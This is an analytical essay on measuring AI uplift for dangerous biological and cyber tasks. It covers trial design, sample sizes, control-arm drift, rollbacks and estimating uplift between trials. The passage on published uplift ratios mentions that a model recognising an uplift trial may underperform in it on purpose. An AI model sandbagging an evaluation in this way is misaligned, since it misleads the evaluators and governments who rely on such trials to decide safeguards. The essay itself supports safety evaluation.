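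In a laboratory trial, an early look would detect only a very large effect. Suppose a trial plans for 46 people in each arm, with true success rates of 5% for controls and 25% for AI users. Halfway through, with 23 people in each arm, there would likely be about one success among controls and six among AI users. An exact test gives a p-value of about 0.10, so the trial would continue. The AI arm would need ten successes, or 43%, to cross the early limit. Even so, a government would most want early notice of a model that helped novices succeed at that rate. Estimates from trials that stop early tend to be too high, so the team would have to include that warning when reporting the figure.

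Dropping a model because a newer one has replaced it doesn't affect the false-positive rate, since the decision depends on the release calendar and not on the results. Testing more models, however, raises the chance of at least one false positive. If none of three models helps and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, that chance approaches 14%. A trial team has to decide in advance whether to control this combined rate or the rate for each model. According to *Statistical Modeling to Adjust for Time Trends in Adaptive Platform Trials* (2025), designing these trials requires extensive computer simulation to check properties such as these error rates.

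### Why the control arm has to run at the same time

A standing trial collects more control participants each month, and analysts will be tempted to use them all. For a model that joins in the second year, control participants assigned after it joined are concurrent controls, and those assigned earlier are non-concurrent. *On the use of non-concurrent controls in platform trials*, a review of medical practice, explains that using the earlier group adds statistical power but can bias the estimate and produce more false positives if results drift over time. In medicine, drift can come from changes in the patients, the disease, the standard of care or how researchers assess the outcome, according to *Developing generic templates to shape the future for conducting integrated research platform trials*.

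The control arm's success rate has more reasons to drift in an uplift trial and would probably drift faster. Suppose 6.6% of the control arm succeed in the first year and 12% in the second, because by then ordinary websites include AI answers and recruits have learned more from AI tools. Suppose also that 18% of people given a new model succeed in the second year.

| Control group used | Control success rate | Uplift | Risk ratio |
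|---|---|---|---|
| First year only (non-concurrent) | 6.6% | 11.4 points | 2.7 |
| Both years pooled, in equal numbers | 9.3% | 8.7 points | 1.9 |
| Second year only (concurrent) | 12% | 6 points | 1.5 |

Only the last row shows what the new model adds to what people could do without it that year.

Active Site's recruitment shows how easily the participant pool can change between trials. Half of its 2025 participants studied a biological subject. In 2026 Active Site advertised for a "Summer Humanities Fellow" and wanted data on people "of various backgrounds". If the new recruits know less biology, comparing the 2026 AI users with the 2025 control arm would understate the newer models' effect.

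Analysts can try to correct for drift with a regression that estimates a separate effect for each period. *Optimal allocation strategies in platform trials with continuous endpoints* defines a period as a stretch in which the share of people assigned to each arm stays constant, because changing those shares during a time trend introduces bias. The usual regression assumes that time affects every arm equally. That assumption is doubtful in uplift studies, since growing skill with AI raises success only in the arms that use it, while AI answers on search pages mainly help the control arm.

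The early controls are still useful because uplift alone can hide a rise in what people can do, which one expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called a "boiling frog" problem. A standing trial should therefore also publish the control arm's success rate for each period. In the example, the uplift from the new model is 6 points, but the success rate of novices using the latest tools is 11.4 points higher than that of novices working without AI a year earlier.

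Control arms may become harder to maintain, as METR found when software developers refused to work without AI. Paskov and colleagues describe a way around this for everyday work. Companies often release a new product in phases because they can't supply everyone at once. If an AI company randomized the order, the people still waiting would form a concurrent control arm at little cost, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already had. However, the comparison would measure only the gain over the older model, and it wouldn't suit dangerous tasks, which companies can't ask ordinary customers to attempt.

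### How many people a trial needs

The number of participants depends mostly on how small a difference the trial has to detect. If p₀ is the success rate in the control arm and p₁ the rate with AI, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power. For success rates of 5% and 25%,

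n = 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.04 ≈ 46.

For 6.6% and 13.2%, a doubling of the rate in Active Site's control arm, n is about 317. The difference is a third as large and appears squared in the denominator, so the trial needs about seven times as many people. (The figure of about 440 given earlier was for 90% power and a slightly smaller increase.)

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects and allows a looser one for direct replications. The table gives both levels. Its last column applies to a continuous trial with one AI arm and one control arm, tested at the 5% level. The next part explains the calculation.

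| Success rates compared | Where they come from | People per arm, 5% level | People per arm, 0.5% level | Weeks to the last session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 25% | The Forecasting Research Institute's scenario of a large effect | 46 | 78 | 13 |
| 6.6% and 21.6% | Righetti's example of a 15-point uplift | 81 | 137 | 16 |
| 55.3% and 68.8% | The 2025 results for cell culture | 199 | 337 | 29 |
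| 6.6% and 13.2% | A doubling of the 2025 control rate | 317 | 539 | 41 |
| 6.6% and 11% | The institute's median forecast for 2030 | 647 | 1,097 | 76 |

A repeat of the 2025 trial at its original size, with about 77 people in each arm, would therefore have nearly 80% power to detect Righetti's 15-point uplift and more than enough to detect the institute's scenario. It would probably miss a doubling. If the forecasters' median of 7% for 2026 is right and the control rate stays at 6.6%, a trial would need about 62,000 people in each arm to detect the difference.

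On a rough straight line through the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional forecasts, a rise in novice success from 6.6% to 13.2% would add about 0.13 percentage points to the outbreak risk, while a rise from 5% to 25% would add 0.4. The smaller change therefore affects the forecasts less, yet detecting it takes a more expensive trial. This is a reason to run frequent trials of moderate size, which would detect large changes, although their null results would be weak evidence about small ones.

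Detecting a change in uplift between rounds takes more participants than detecting uplift in one round. Suppose AI adds nothing in the first round and 15 percentage points in the second, with a control rate of 6.6% in both. The team needs about 81 people per arm to show uplift in the second round, but about 124 per arm in both rounds to show that uplift has grown. Comparing rounds also assumes that the tasks, recruits and rules stayed the same.

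### Recruitment sets the pace

In a continuous trial, the time from a model's arrival to the end of its last session is

T = k × n / a + d,

where k is the number of arms, n the number of people in each, a the number of new participants who start each week, and d the weeks that each person spends in the trial. If a laboratory has room for 153 people at a time and each stays for eight weeks, about 19 can start each week.

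With one model and a control arm, recruiting 46 people per arm would take about five weeks. The last participants would finish eight weeks later, 13 weeks after the model joined. With three models and one control, the same trial would take 18 weeks because recruits would be split among more arms. Detecting a doubling would take 41 weeks with one model and 74 with three. For comparison, the median leader of Epoch AI's index since early 2024 has held first place for about seven weeks.

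A larger laboratory would shorten recruitment but not the eight weeks that each person needs. A trial of written tasks could shorten both, and a team that already has volunteers waiting could start a new arm within days. RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital and the treatments fitted into their care, whereas an uplift team has to find people who have little experience, can attend every weekday and will accept either arm.

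The saving from a shared control also depends on testing models at the same time. If each of three models leaves the trial before the next joins, each needs its own concurrent controls, and the trial uses as many people as three separate trials. Testing several developers' leading models in the same months makes better use of the control arm. A six-monthly series testing three developers' models would need four arms of 77 people, or 308 in each round, about twice the size of the 2025 trial.

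At the 2026 rates, paying 308 participants would cost $1.4 million to $2.0 million. Paying 634, enough for a single comparison to detect a doubling, would cost $2.8 million to $4.2 million. These figures exclude staff, materials and laboratory space. Righetti's claim that cost is a minor barrier therefore holds for a trial of the 2025 size but is harder to defend for one that could measure small effects.

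### When a release cannot be reversed

Righetti limits his proposal to releases that developers can at least partly reverse. A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can tighten the safeguards for everyone if a later trial finds a large uplift. He thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable in that case if misuse is unlikely. The argument fails when nobody can roll back the release, when the possible harm between trials is intolerable, or when the next trial is too far away.

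The exposure could last longer than a few months. A model released the day after a round begins would not be tested until the next round, six months later. Two months of fieldwork and two of analysis would bring the total to ten months, after which the developer would still need to strengthen the safeguards. In a continuous trial with 46 people in each arm, a result for the same model would take about five months, with the same two months for analysis. An early private report to the developer and the government would shorten both periods. Precautionary safeguards like those Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4 would lower the risk in the meantime.

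A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so a trial that finishes after the release can only document the problem. The developer would need the result before release, which in the example means holding the model back for about five months. A series of trials on closed models could still help, because if open models reach the same capabilities some months later, a trial of today's closed models gives some warning about next year's open ones. But the developer would have to use benchmarks to judge when open models had caught up, and benchmark scores have been a poor guide to uplift before.

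Even for closed models, a rollback can't take away the plans and skills people acquired while the weaker safeguards were in force. Whether six months is short enough therefore depends on how much a malicious user could do in that time, which an eight-week trial can only partly measure.

### Several releases between two trials

In the six months to 9 June 2026, five models took the lead on Epoch AI's index, from GPT-5.2 Pro to Claude Fable 5. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves 7 points between trials held six months apart.

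Righetti's proposal already allows for this, since benchmarks cover the models released between trials and evaluators use each trial to check how well the benchmarks did. But at two trials a year, evaluators would have only four pairs of benchmark scores and uplift estimates after two years, each estimate with a wide interval. They could notice that a benchmark had become badly misleading, but they could hardly estimate how many points of uplift correspond to each benchmark point. Benchmarks also saturate, so the fourth pair may use a different benchmark from the first.

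If a series of trials keeps the same tasks and scoring, its results are comparable, an advantage that separate studies by different teams lack. Several experts told Paskov and colleagues that shared task libraries would bring large economies of scale, and suggested that groups of organisations could build them together. Published tasks can become less useful over time, because later models may have learned from discussion of them and later recruits may have read it. A standing trial would need to keep some tasks unpublished and replace others gradually, using old and new tasks in the same round to check whether they are equally hard.

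### Harder trials with experts

Active Site's trial addressed one threat, a novice learning laboratory work. Other threats may matter more, such as a trained team using AI to develop a new weapon. Righetti expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, and scoring original research is harder than checking whether someone completed an established procedure. Research on dangerous subjects also needs closer oversight. He wants researchers to begin piloting designs now.

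Suitable participants are hard to recruit in other fields too. An expert who studied AI in legal work told Paskov and colleagues that their team had recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Researchers who study attackers can't recruit real ones, so they use stand-ins with different motives.

Running trials with experts every six months looks unrealistic because it would take too many people. To detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations in a graded score, which is usually considered large, a trial needs about 25 people in each arm. Testing three models against a control would therefore take 100 experts, or 200 a year for two rounds. Hardly anyone could do the same task twice, because they would remember it. Anthropic's written trials had between six and 12 biologists in each group. A yearly trial of one or two models is more plausible for experts, but it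 would mean a longer lag in evidence on the threat that developers find hardest to judge.

### What has begun

No developer, institute or government appears to have announced a platform trial of AI uplift with a continuing control arm. The closest equivalents are repeated or separately commissioned studies.

The UK government has paid for at least one large trial. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the study described in RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a single randomized trial focused on lower-skilled attackers. In it, 157 people attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. During those months, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro each took the lead on Epoch AI's index.

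The institute also does its own laboratory work with novices, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from 2025, the institute said that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus with AI as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI's help. A permanent government team with its own laboratory could run the kind of series Righetti describes, though the institute does not seem to have committed to a schedule.

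Active Site has come closest to running a series of trials. Its leaders say on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, that they expect to have data from "a new 2026 novice uplift study", including chat logs, laboratory notebooks and results for each task (MATS's *Active Site*). The summer position ran from 26 June to 21 August 2026, almost the same dates as the 2025 trial. Active Site advertised another eight-week term at the same hourly rate, from 24 September to 20 November (Active Site's *Research Protocol Technician*). It also offered 12-week and 16-week posts on DNA assembly that run into December (Active Site's *Molecular Biology Associate*).

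These advertisements don't say whether the autumn workers are trial participants or whether they are randomly assigned to arms. The two eight-week terms began 90 days apart, so if both were rounds of a trial, the rounds were twice as frequent as Righetti proposed. Publication could still slow the series. If Active Site takes as long to publish the summer 2026 data as it took to publish the 2025 data, the results will appear around 17 February 2027, almost exactly a year after the first paper.

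## Proposals for estimating uplift between trials

Even with a trial every six months, developers would have to decide how to release several new, untested models between trials. Some proposals would make human studies easier to run or compare. Others would estimate a new model's uplift from older trials, which takes days instead of months but adds new sources of error.

### Why researchers can't rerun an uplift study

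The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Fifteen were randomized trials, and seven examined how AI could help an attacker. Unlike a benchmark, such a study needs new people for every new model. One interviewee said that bringing back the same group six months later would not isolate the model's effect, because people would have become more used to working with AI.

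Models can also change without notice during a study. An interviewee designing a cybersecurity experiment found that a publicly available model had begun refusing many more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. The comparison with the control arm remains valid if an update reaches every participant at once, as with the models added during Active Site's trial, but not if it reaches some participants earlier than others. This problem is much more likely to affect a three-month study than one lasting an afternoon.

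### Fixed snapshots

The interviewees propose using a versioned snapshot, a copy of the model that the developer promises not to alter during the study. The version label should cover the whole configuration, including safety filters and tools, since a change to any of these can affect the results. Developers could give researchers access to sensitive versions in a secure environment. These measures depend on the developer's cooperation, which may be hard to obtain or keep.

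A snapshot does not make a study any faster. Its main value comes later. If the developer keeps the snapshot, evaluators can score the old model on benchmarks that did not exist when the trial took place, which becomes necessary once the older benchmarks stop distinguishing between models. Researchers can also give the old model to some participants in a new trial and a newer model to others. The new model's uplift over the internet is then

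U_new = U_old × (success with the new model ÷ success with the old model).

The two parts add on the log scale, and so do their squared standard errors. If each has a standard error of 0.32, the combined standard error is about 0.45. The calculation also assumes that the old model's uplift hasn't changed, although its users and the control arm may have.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared two models in this way. Novices had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using only a pre-launch version of the Beam model or Kimi K3, an already released open-weight model. They did not know which model they had. Because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, the report concludes only that neither model gives novices material uplift. A comparison between two models can't show that, since both might have helped equally. The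 conclusion would have to rest on how poor the plans were in absolute terms.

### Shared tasks and criteria

Paskov and colleagues note that the shared task libraries their interviewees proposed could lead researchers to converge on what they can measure instead of what matters. One interviewee suggested asking experts and decision-makers before a study whether its tasks represent the real danger, and registering in advance what each possible result would mean.

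Studies need to agree on more than tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) finds that existing studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks also differ in how they define a novice, what the control group may use and what result counts as uplift. The framework, developed at Amazon, fixes these choices in advance. For example, a biology novice must have completed at least one relevant college course but not a degree in the subject. Active Site's trial set its limit by laboratory experience instead, so the two definitions would admit different people as novices.

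Gupta and colleagues tried the framework in a large pre-release study with three groups. One group planned an attack with only public tools on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. The other two groups took part only on the first day, one with only public tools and the other with the model. Comparing first-day plans measures how much the model helps people write a plan, while comparing the first group's two versions measures how much it helps them improve one. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the first group's improvement may come from having another day.

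The study confirmed material uplift only in the radiological domain. Separate results for each domain are useful for choosing tasks for a library, because a single average over all four could have hidden the difference.

### Staggered rollouts as natural experiments

A phased release gives the strongest evidence when the company randomizes the order in which people get access. If the company sets the order for practical reasons, such as server capacity in different regions, researchers can still treat the release as a natural experiment, provided those reasons are unrelated to how well people would have performed without the model.

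Suppose a company gives a new coding assistant to region A in March and to region B in June. Between February and April, the share of tasks finished on time rises from 40% to 52% in region A and from 38% to 42% in region B. Region A would probably also have risen by 4 points without the assistant, so researchers attribute the other 8 points to it.

However, if the company starts with its most enthusiastic customers, the estimate will be too high for everyone else. The method also doesn't suit dangerous tasks, so researchers would have to measure uplift on a harmless task and assume that the result carries over. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, warn that findings from benign tasks don't readily generalize to malicious ones, where people hide their methods and the worst case matters more than the average.

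### AI agents as participants

An interviewee from an AI company suggested using AI agents as extra participants in pilot studies. Agents can work through a protocol quickly and expose ambiguous instructions, or loopholes that let someone score well without doing the task.

*UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool for testing a study's questions before real people see them. A researcher specifies a population, and a language model generates 50 simulated people with biographies, who answer the questions. The researcher reads the model's reasoning to see whether different groups would understand a question the same way, and corrects any problems before giving the questions to the human participants, who still provide the findings.

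The evidence for replacing people altogether is much weaker. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with real users from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on set requests to an AI agent, and found the simulated users to be unreliable proxies. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), simulated participants matched how people changed their minds only when the researchers gave the simulated participants realistic starting opinions. According to *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026), researchers must establish that agents and humans behave alike before making a claim about people.

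The difficulty is greater for uplift studies, because a simulated novice has to be ignorant of the same things as a real one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models often did better alone than with a novice, so an agent playing a novice could easily ask better questions than a real one would. The agent also can't do physical lab work, so it can't show how often people will fail at the bench, which is the number Active Site's planners got most wrong.

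### Fitting uplift to a faster measure

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to estimate a new model's uplift from trials of older models and from benchmark scores. This gives a bridging estimate. Researchers run the same human trial on several models and score each of those models on a benchmark. They then fit a line through the pairs, for example

ln U = α + βx,

where U is the uplift ratio, x is the benchmark score and β shows how much the log of the uplift rises with each point. When a new model comes out, they run only the benchmark and read its expected uplift off the line. Vaccaro and colleagues would use this for minor versions, reserving human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passes a set threshold.

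One trial cannot provide β, because a flat line and a steep line can both pass through a single point. If K trials have the same standard error s, and the frontier advances by the same amount between each trial and the next, the standard error of the estimate one step beyond the last trial is

s × √[(4K + 2) / (K(K − 1))].

The formula is undefined when K = 1 because the denominator is zero. The table uses s = 0.32, roughly the error in the pooled estimate from Active Site's trial, and an interval of six months between trials, as Righetti proposed in his post for METR. The last column shows the 95% range around a predicted uplift ratio of 2.

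| Earlier trials | Time from first trial to last | Standard error (log scale) | Range around a ratio of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | Cannot be calculated | – |
| 2 | 6 months | 0.72 | 0.5 to 8.1 |
| 3 | 12 months | 0.49 | 0.8 to 5.2 |
| 4 | 18 months | 0.39 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| 6 | 30 months | 0.30 | 1.1 to 3.6 |

The estimate would need five trials, spread over two years, to be about as precise as a new trial. These figures are optimistic because they assume the relationship is exactly a straight line and nothing else changes between trials.

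The formula from Vaccaro and colleagues can include many benchmarks, each with its own coefficient, but a formula with three coefficients will fit any three trials exactly, which leaves no way to estimate its error. Extra benchmarks may also add little information. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) finds that public scores vary along roughly two dimensions, so many benchmarks largely repeat one another. A practical bridge would probably use one or two combined scores.

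### What the published ratios show

No published study appears to have fitted such a line for a dangerous capability, but Vaccaro and colleagues list the ratios that developers have reported. On a written virus-reconstruction task, Anthropic's figures were 1.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5. The first and last of these models are about 8 points apart on Epoch AI's index. The line between them has a slope of

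(ln 1.97 − ln 1.32) / 8 ≈ 0.05,

so each index point raises the ratio by about 5%, and a model 10 points above Opus 4.5 should have a ratio of about 3.2.

Any rising line through these results would predict a ratio above 1.97 for the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, but by one account it was only 1.7. If the control group averaged 0.37 of full marks, as that account says, even a perfect score with AI would give a ratio of 2.7, so the predicted 3.2 would be impossible. A bridge should model the scores with and without AI separately, on a scale that keeps predictions from exceeding full marks, and then calculate the ratio.

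Ratios are also unreliable when unaided success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability. In a small trial, though, the lack of successes might be due to chance. If the true unaided success rate were 6.6%, the rate in Active Site's control arm, a control group of ten would have no successes about half the time.

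The same model can also produce different ratios in different trials. In the list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has a ratio of 2.1 for planning how to acquire a biological weapon in one Anthropic trial and 1.5 in a later one. If evaluators had tested a new model in the second trial and compared its ratio with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratio from the first, they would have mistaken a difference between trials for a difference between models.

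*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents uplift results alongside benchmark scores for successive models and describes biological uplift as ambiguous, uneven and specific to each stage of the work. It suggests that the weaker result for Claude Opus 4.6 might be an artefact, because a model that recognizes an uplift trial may underperform in it. If so, a trend line through the uplift results would include a misleading point.

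Including other kinds of study would add data points, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against directly comparing uplift from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work. That leaves one usable data point for laboratory work, from Active Site's trial, so no trend can be estimated.

### When a benchmark is a safe substitute

Even with many trials, a bridge works only if the benchmark measures the model properties that affect people's success. Suppose a developer improves a model's answers to precisely worded expert questions. The benchmark score rises, but novices who ask vague questions may do no better. If the developer instead trains the model to ask for missing details, novices may do much better while the score stays the same.

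Gupta and colleagues found such a gap in their own study. Plans that people wrote with the model sometimes received expert-level ratings for their instructions in domains where the study confirmed no material uplift. A developer judging the model by the quality of those instructions would have expected uplift in more domains than the control-group comparison supported.

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, since a blood marker may correlate with patients' survival and still fail to predict which drugs help them live longer. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this lesson to companies that want to release changes to AI products based on automated tests. He proves that a test can fully account for the outcome within every experiment and yet provide no information about which changes will improve it. To trust the test, a company needs both the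 test result and the measured effect on users for a set of past changes. It must also assume that the next change belongs to the same class as those changes.

That assumption is doubtful for uplift studies, because a line fitted to data from chatbots may not hold for agents that can run analyses themselves, or for models that can use a camera to watch someone work.

Noise can also make a good benchmark look useless. Errors in the benchmark flatten the fitted line, and errors in the measured uplift scatter the points around it. In Schultzberg's numerical example, the test truly explains 60% of the variation in outcomes but appears to explain only 24%. Analysts can correct for this if they know the size of each error, which is another reason for uplift studies to publish their standard errors. The correction doesn't help when the true relationship is weak. When Schultzberg applied his method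 to 183 past experiments in the Upworthy Research Archive, he found a weak relationship despite precise measurements, and his rule required a live experiment for every change.

Schultzberg also shows why a bridge that works at first can later fail unnoticed. Under the plan by Vaccaro and colleagues, evaluators would run human trials mainly when predicted uplift was high. If the benchmark began to miss a new kind of help, the affected models would get low predictions and go untested. Schultzberg proposes auditing a random sample of the cases that the rule would have let through. In uplift research, this would mean running trials on some randomly chosen models with low predicted uplift, even though a trial of an apparently harmless model is hard to justify to funders.

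A better benchmark could start from mistakes that people made. Rodriguez and colleagues have come closest to this for a dangerous capability, in their analysis of the chats from Active Site's trial. Evaluators could turn those chats into a standing test by replaying the participants' questions to each new model and counting the errors. The earlier rough calculation of how much correct advice would have helped with molecular cloning is a simple bridging estimate of this type. Its weakness is that a real conversation would go differently once a better model gave a different first answer.

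### Widening an old estimate

Until researchers have enough trials for a bridge, a forecaster can still use an old result honestly by making its interval wider. The pooled estimate by Hong and colleagues, from Active Site's laboratory trial of 153 novices, is a risk ratio of 1.42 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Ratios multiply, so the arithmetic is easier with logarithms. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, which gives

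(ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) / 3.92 ≈ 0.3225.

This covers only the uncertainty about models from mid-2025. To apply the result to models a year newer, the forecaster has to add uncertainty about how uplift has changed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a year of change has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale and an average of zero. The true ratio would then typically move up or down by a factor of up to about 1.65. The two errors combine as

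√(0.3225² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.595,

and the new interval is

exp(ln 1.42 ± 1.96 × 0.595) ≈ 0.44 to 4.6.

A second illustration keeps the same uncertainty but assumes that the ratio grows by 50% in a year, from 1.42 to 2.13. The values in the last two columns are based on a normal distribution for the log of the ratio.

| Assumption | Central ratio | 95% interval | Chance that AI helps at all | Chance that AI at least doubles success |
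|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models, as measured | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% | 14% |
| One year later, no average growth | 1.42 | 0.44 to 4.6 | 72% | 28% |
| One year later, growth of 50% | 2.13 | 0.66 to 6.8 | 90% | 54% |

Allowing for uncertainty about the year raises the chance of a doubling from 14% to 28%, although the central estimate stays the same. A decision-maker who worries about large uplift should therefore become more cautious as a trial result gets older, even without evidence that newer models help more.

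In the no-growth row, the chance that AI makes novices less successful rises from 14% to 28%, which few people would believe about better models. Anyone who finds that implausible already expects some growth and should include it. However, ordinary search tools also improve and could help the control arm catch up.

Neither 0.5 nor 50% comes from a laboratory measurement, but the reported ratios for written tasks suggest such changes are possible. Anthropic's ratio for virus reconstruction rose by a factor of about 1.5 between two models released nine months apart, and its ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet differed by a factor of 1.4 between two trials of the same kind. These ratios contain sampling error and concern planning, so they are only a rough check.

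The interval's width after two years depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. If each year's error is independent, the added uncertainty is 0.5 × √2, or about 0.71, and the interval without growth runs from 0.31 to 6.5. If the forecaster is unsure about a steady growth rate, the first year's error repeats in the second, so the added uncertainty is 1.0 and the interval runs from 0.18 to 11, which hardly constrains a forecast.

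The method also needs an upper limit on the ratio, because a success rate cannot exceed 100%. A ratio of 4.6 is possible for a task that 6.6% of novices complete unaided. In cell culture, 55% of Active Site's control arm succeeded, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.8. When success is common, forecasters should widen the odds ratio instead.

### What each method shortens

| Method | What it shortens | Error it adds |
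|---|---|---|
| Fixed snapshot | Nothing, but it gives an exact date to count from | The tested version may differ from the product people use |
| Shared tasks | Preparation | The tasks may favour what is easy to score |
| Staggered rollout | Recruitment and fieldwork | Early and late users may differ, and the uses are benign |
| Simulated participants | Piloting | Agents may not fail where people fail |
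| Bridging estimate | The wait for the next trial | The slope is uncertain, and the benchmark may miss what helps people |
| Widened old estimate | The wait for the next trial | The result depends on assumed growth and uncertainty |

The four remedies from the interviews would barely shorten the wait between the last session and publication, which was the longest delay in the two larger biology studies. Shared tasks and simulated pilots mainly save preparation time, which doesn't necessarily add much to the lag.

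Bridging and widening avoid the delay because they need no new participants, though both depend on existing human trials. Widening works with one trial and can start today, but its interval soon becomes too wide to rule out much. Bridging could eventually give narrower intervals, but only if researchers keep the same tasks, record exact model versions and preserve the old models for rescoring.
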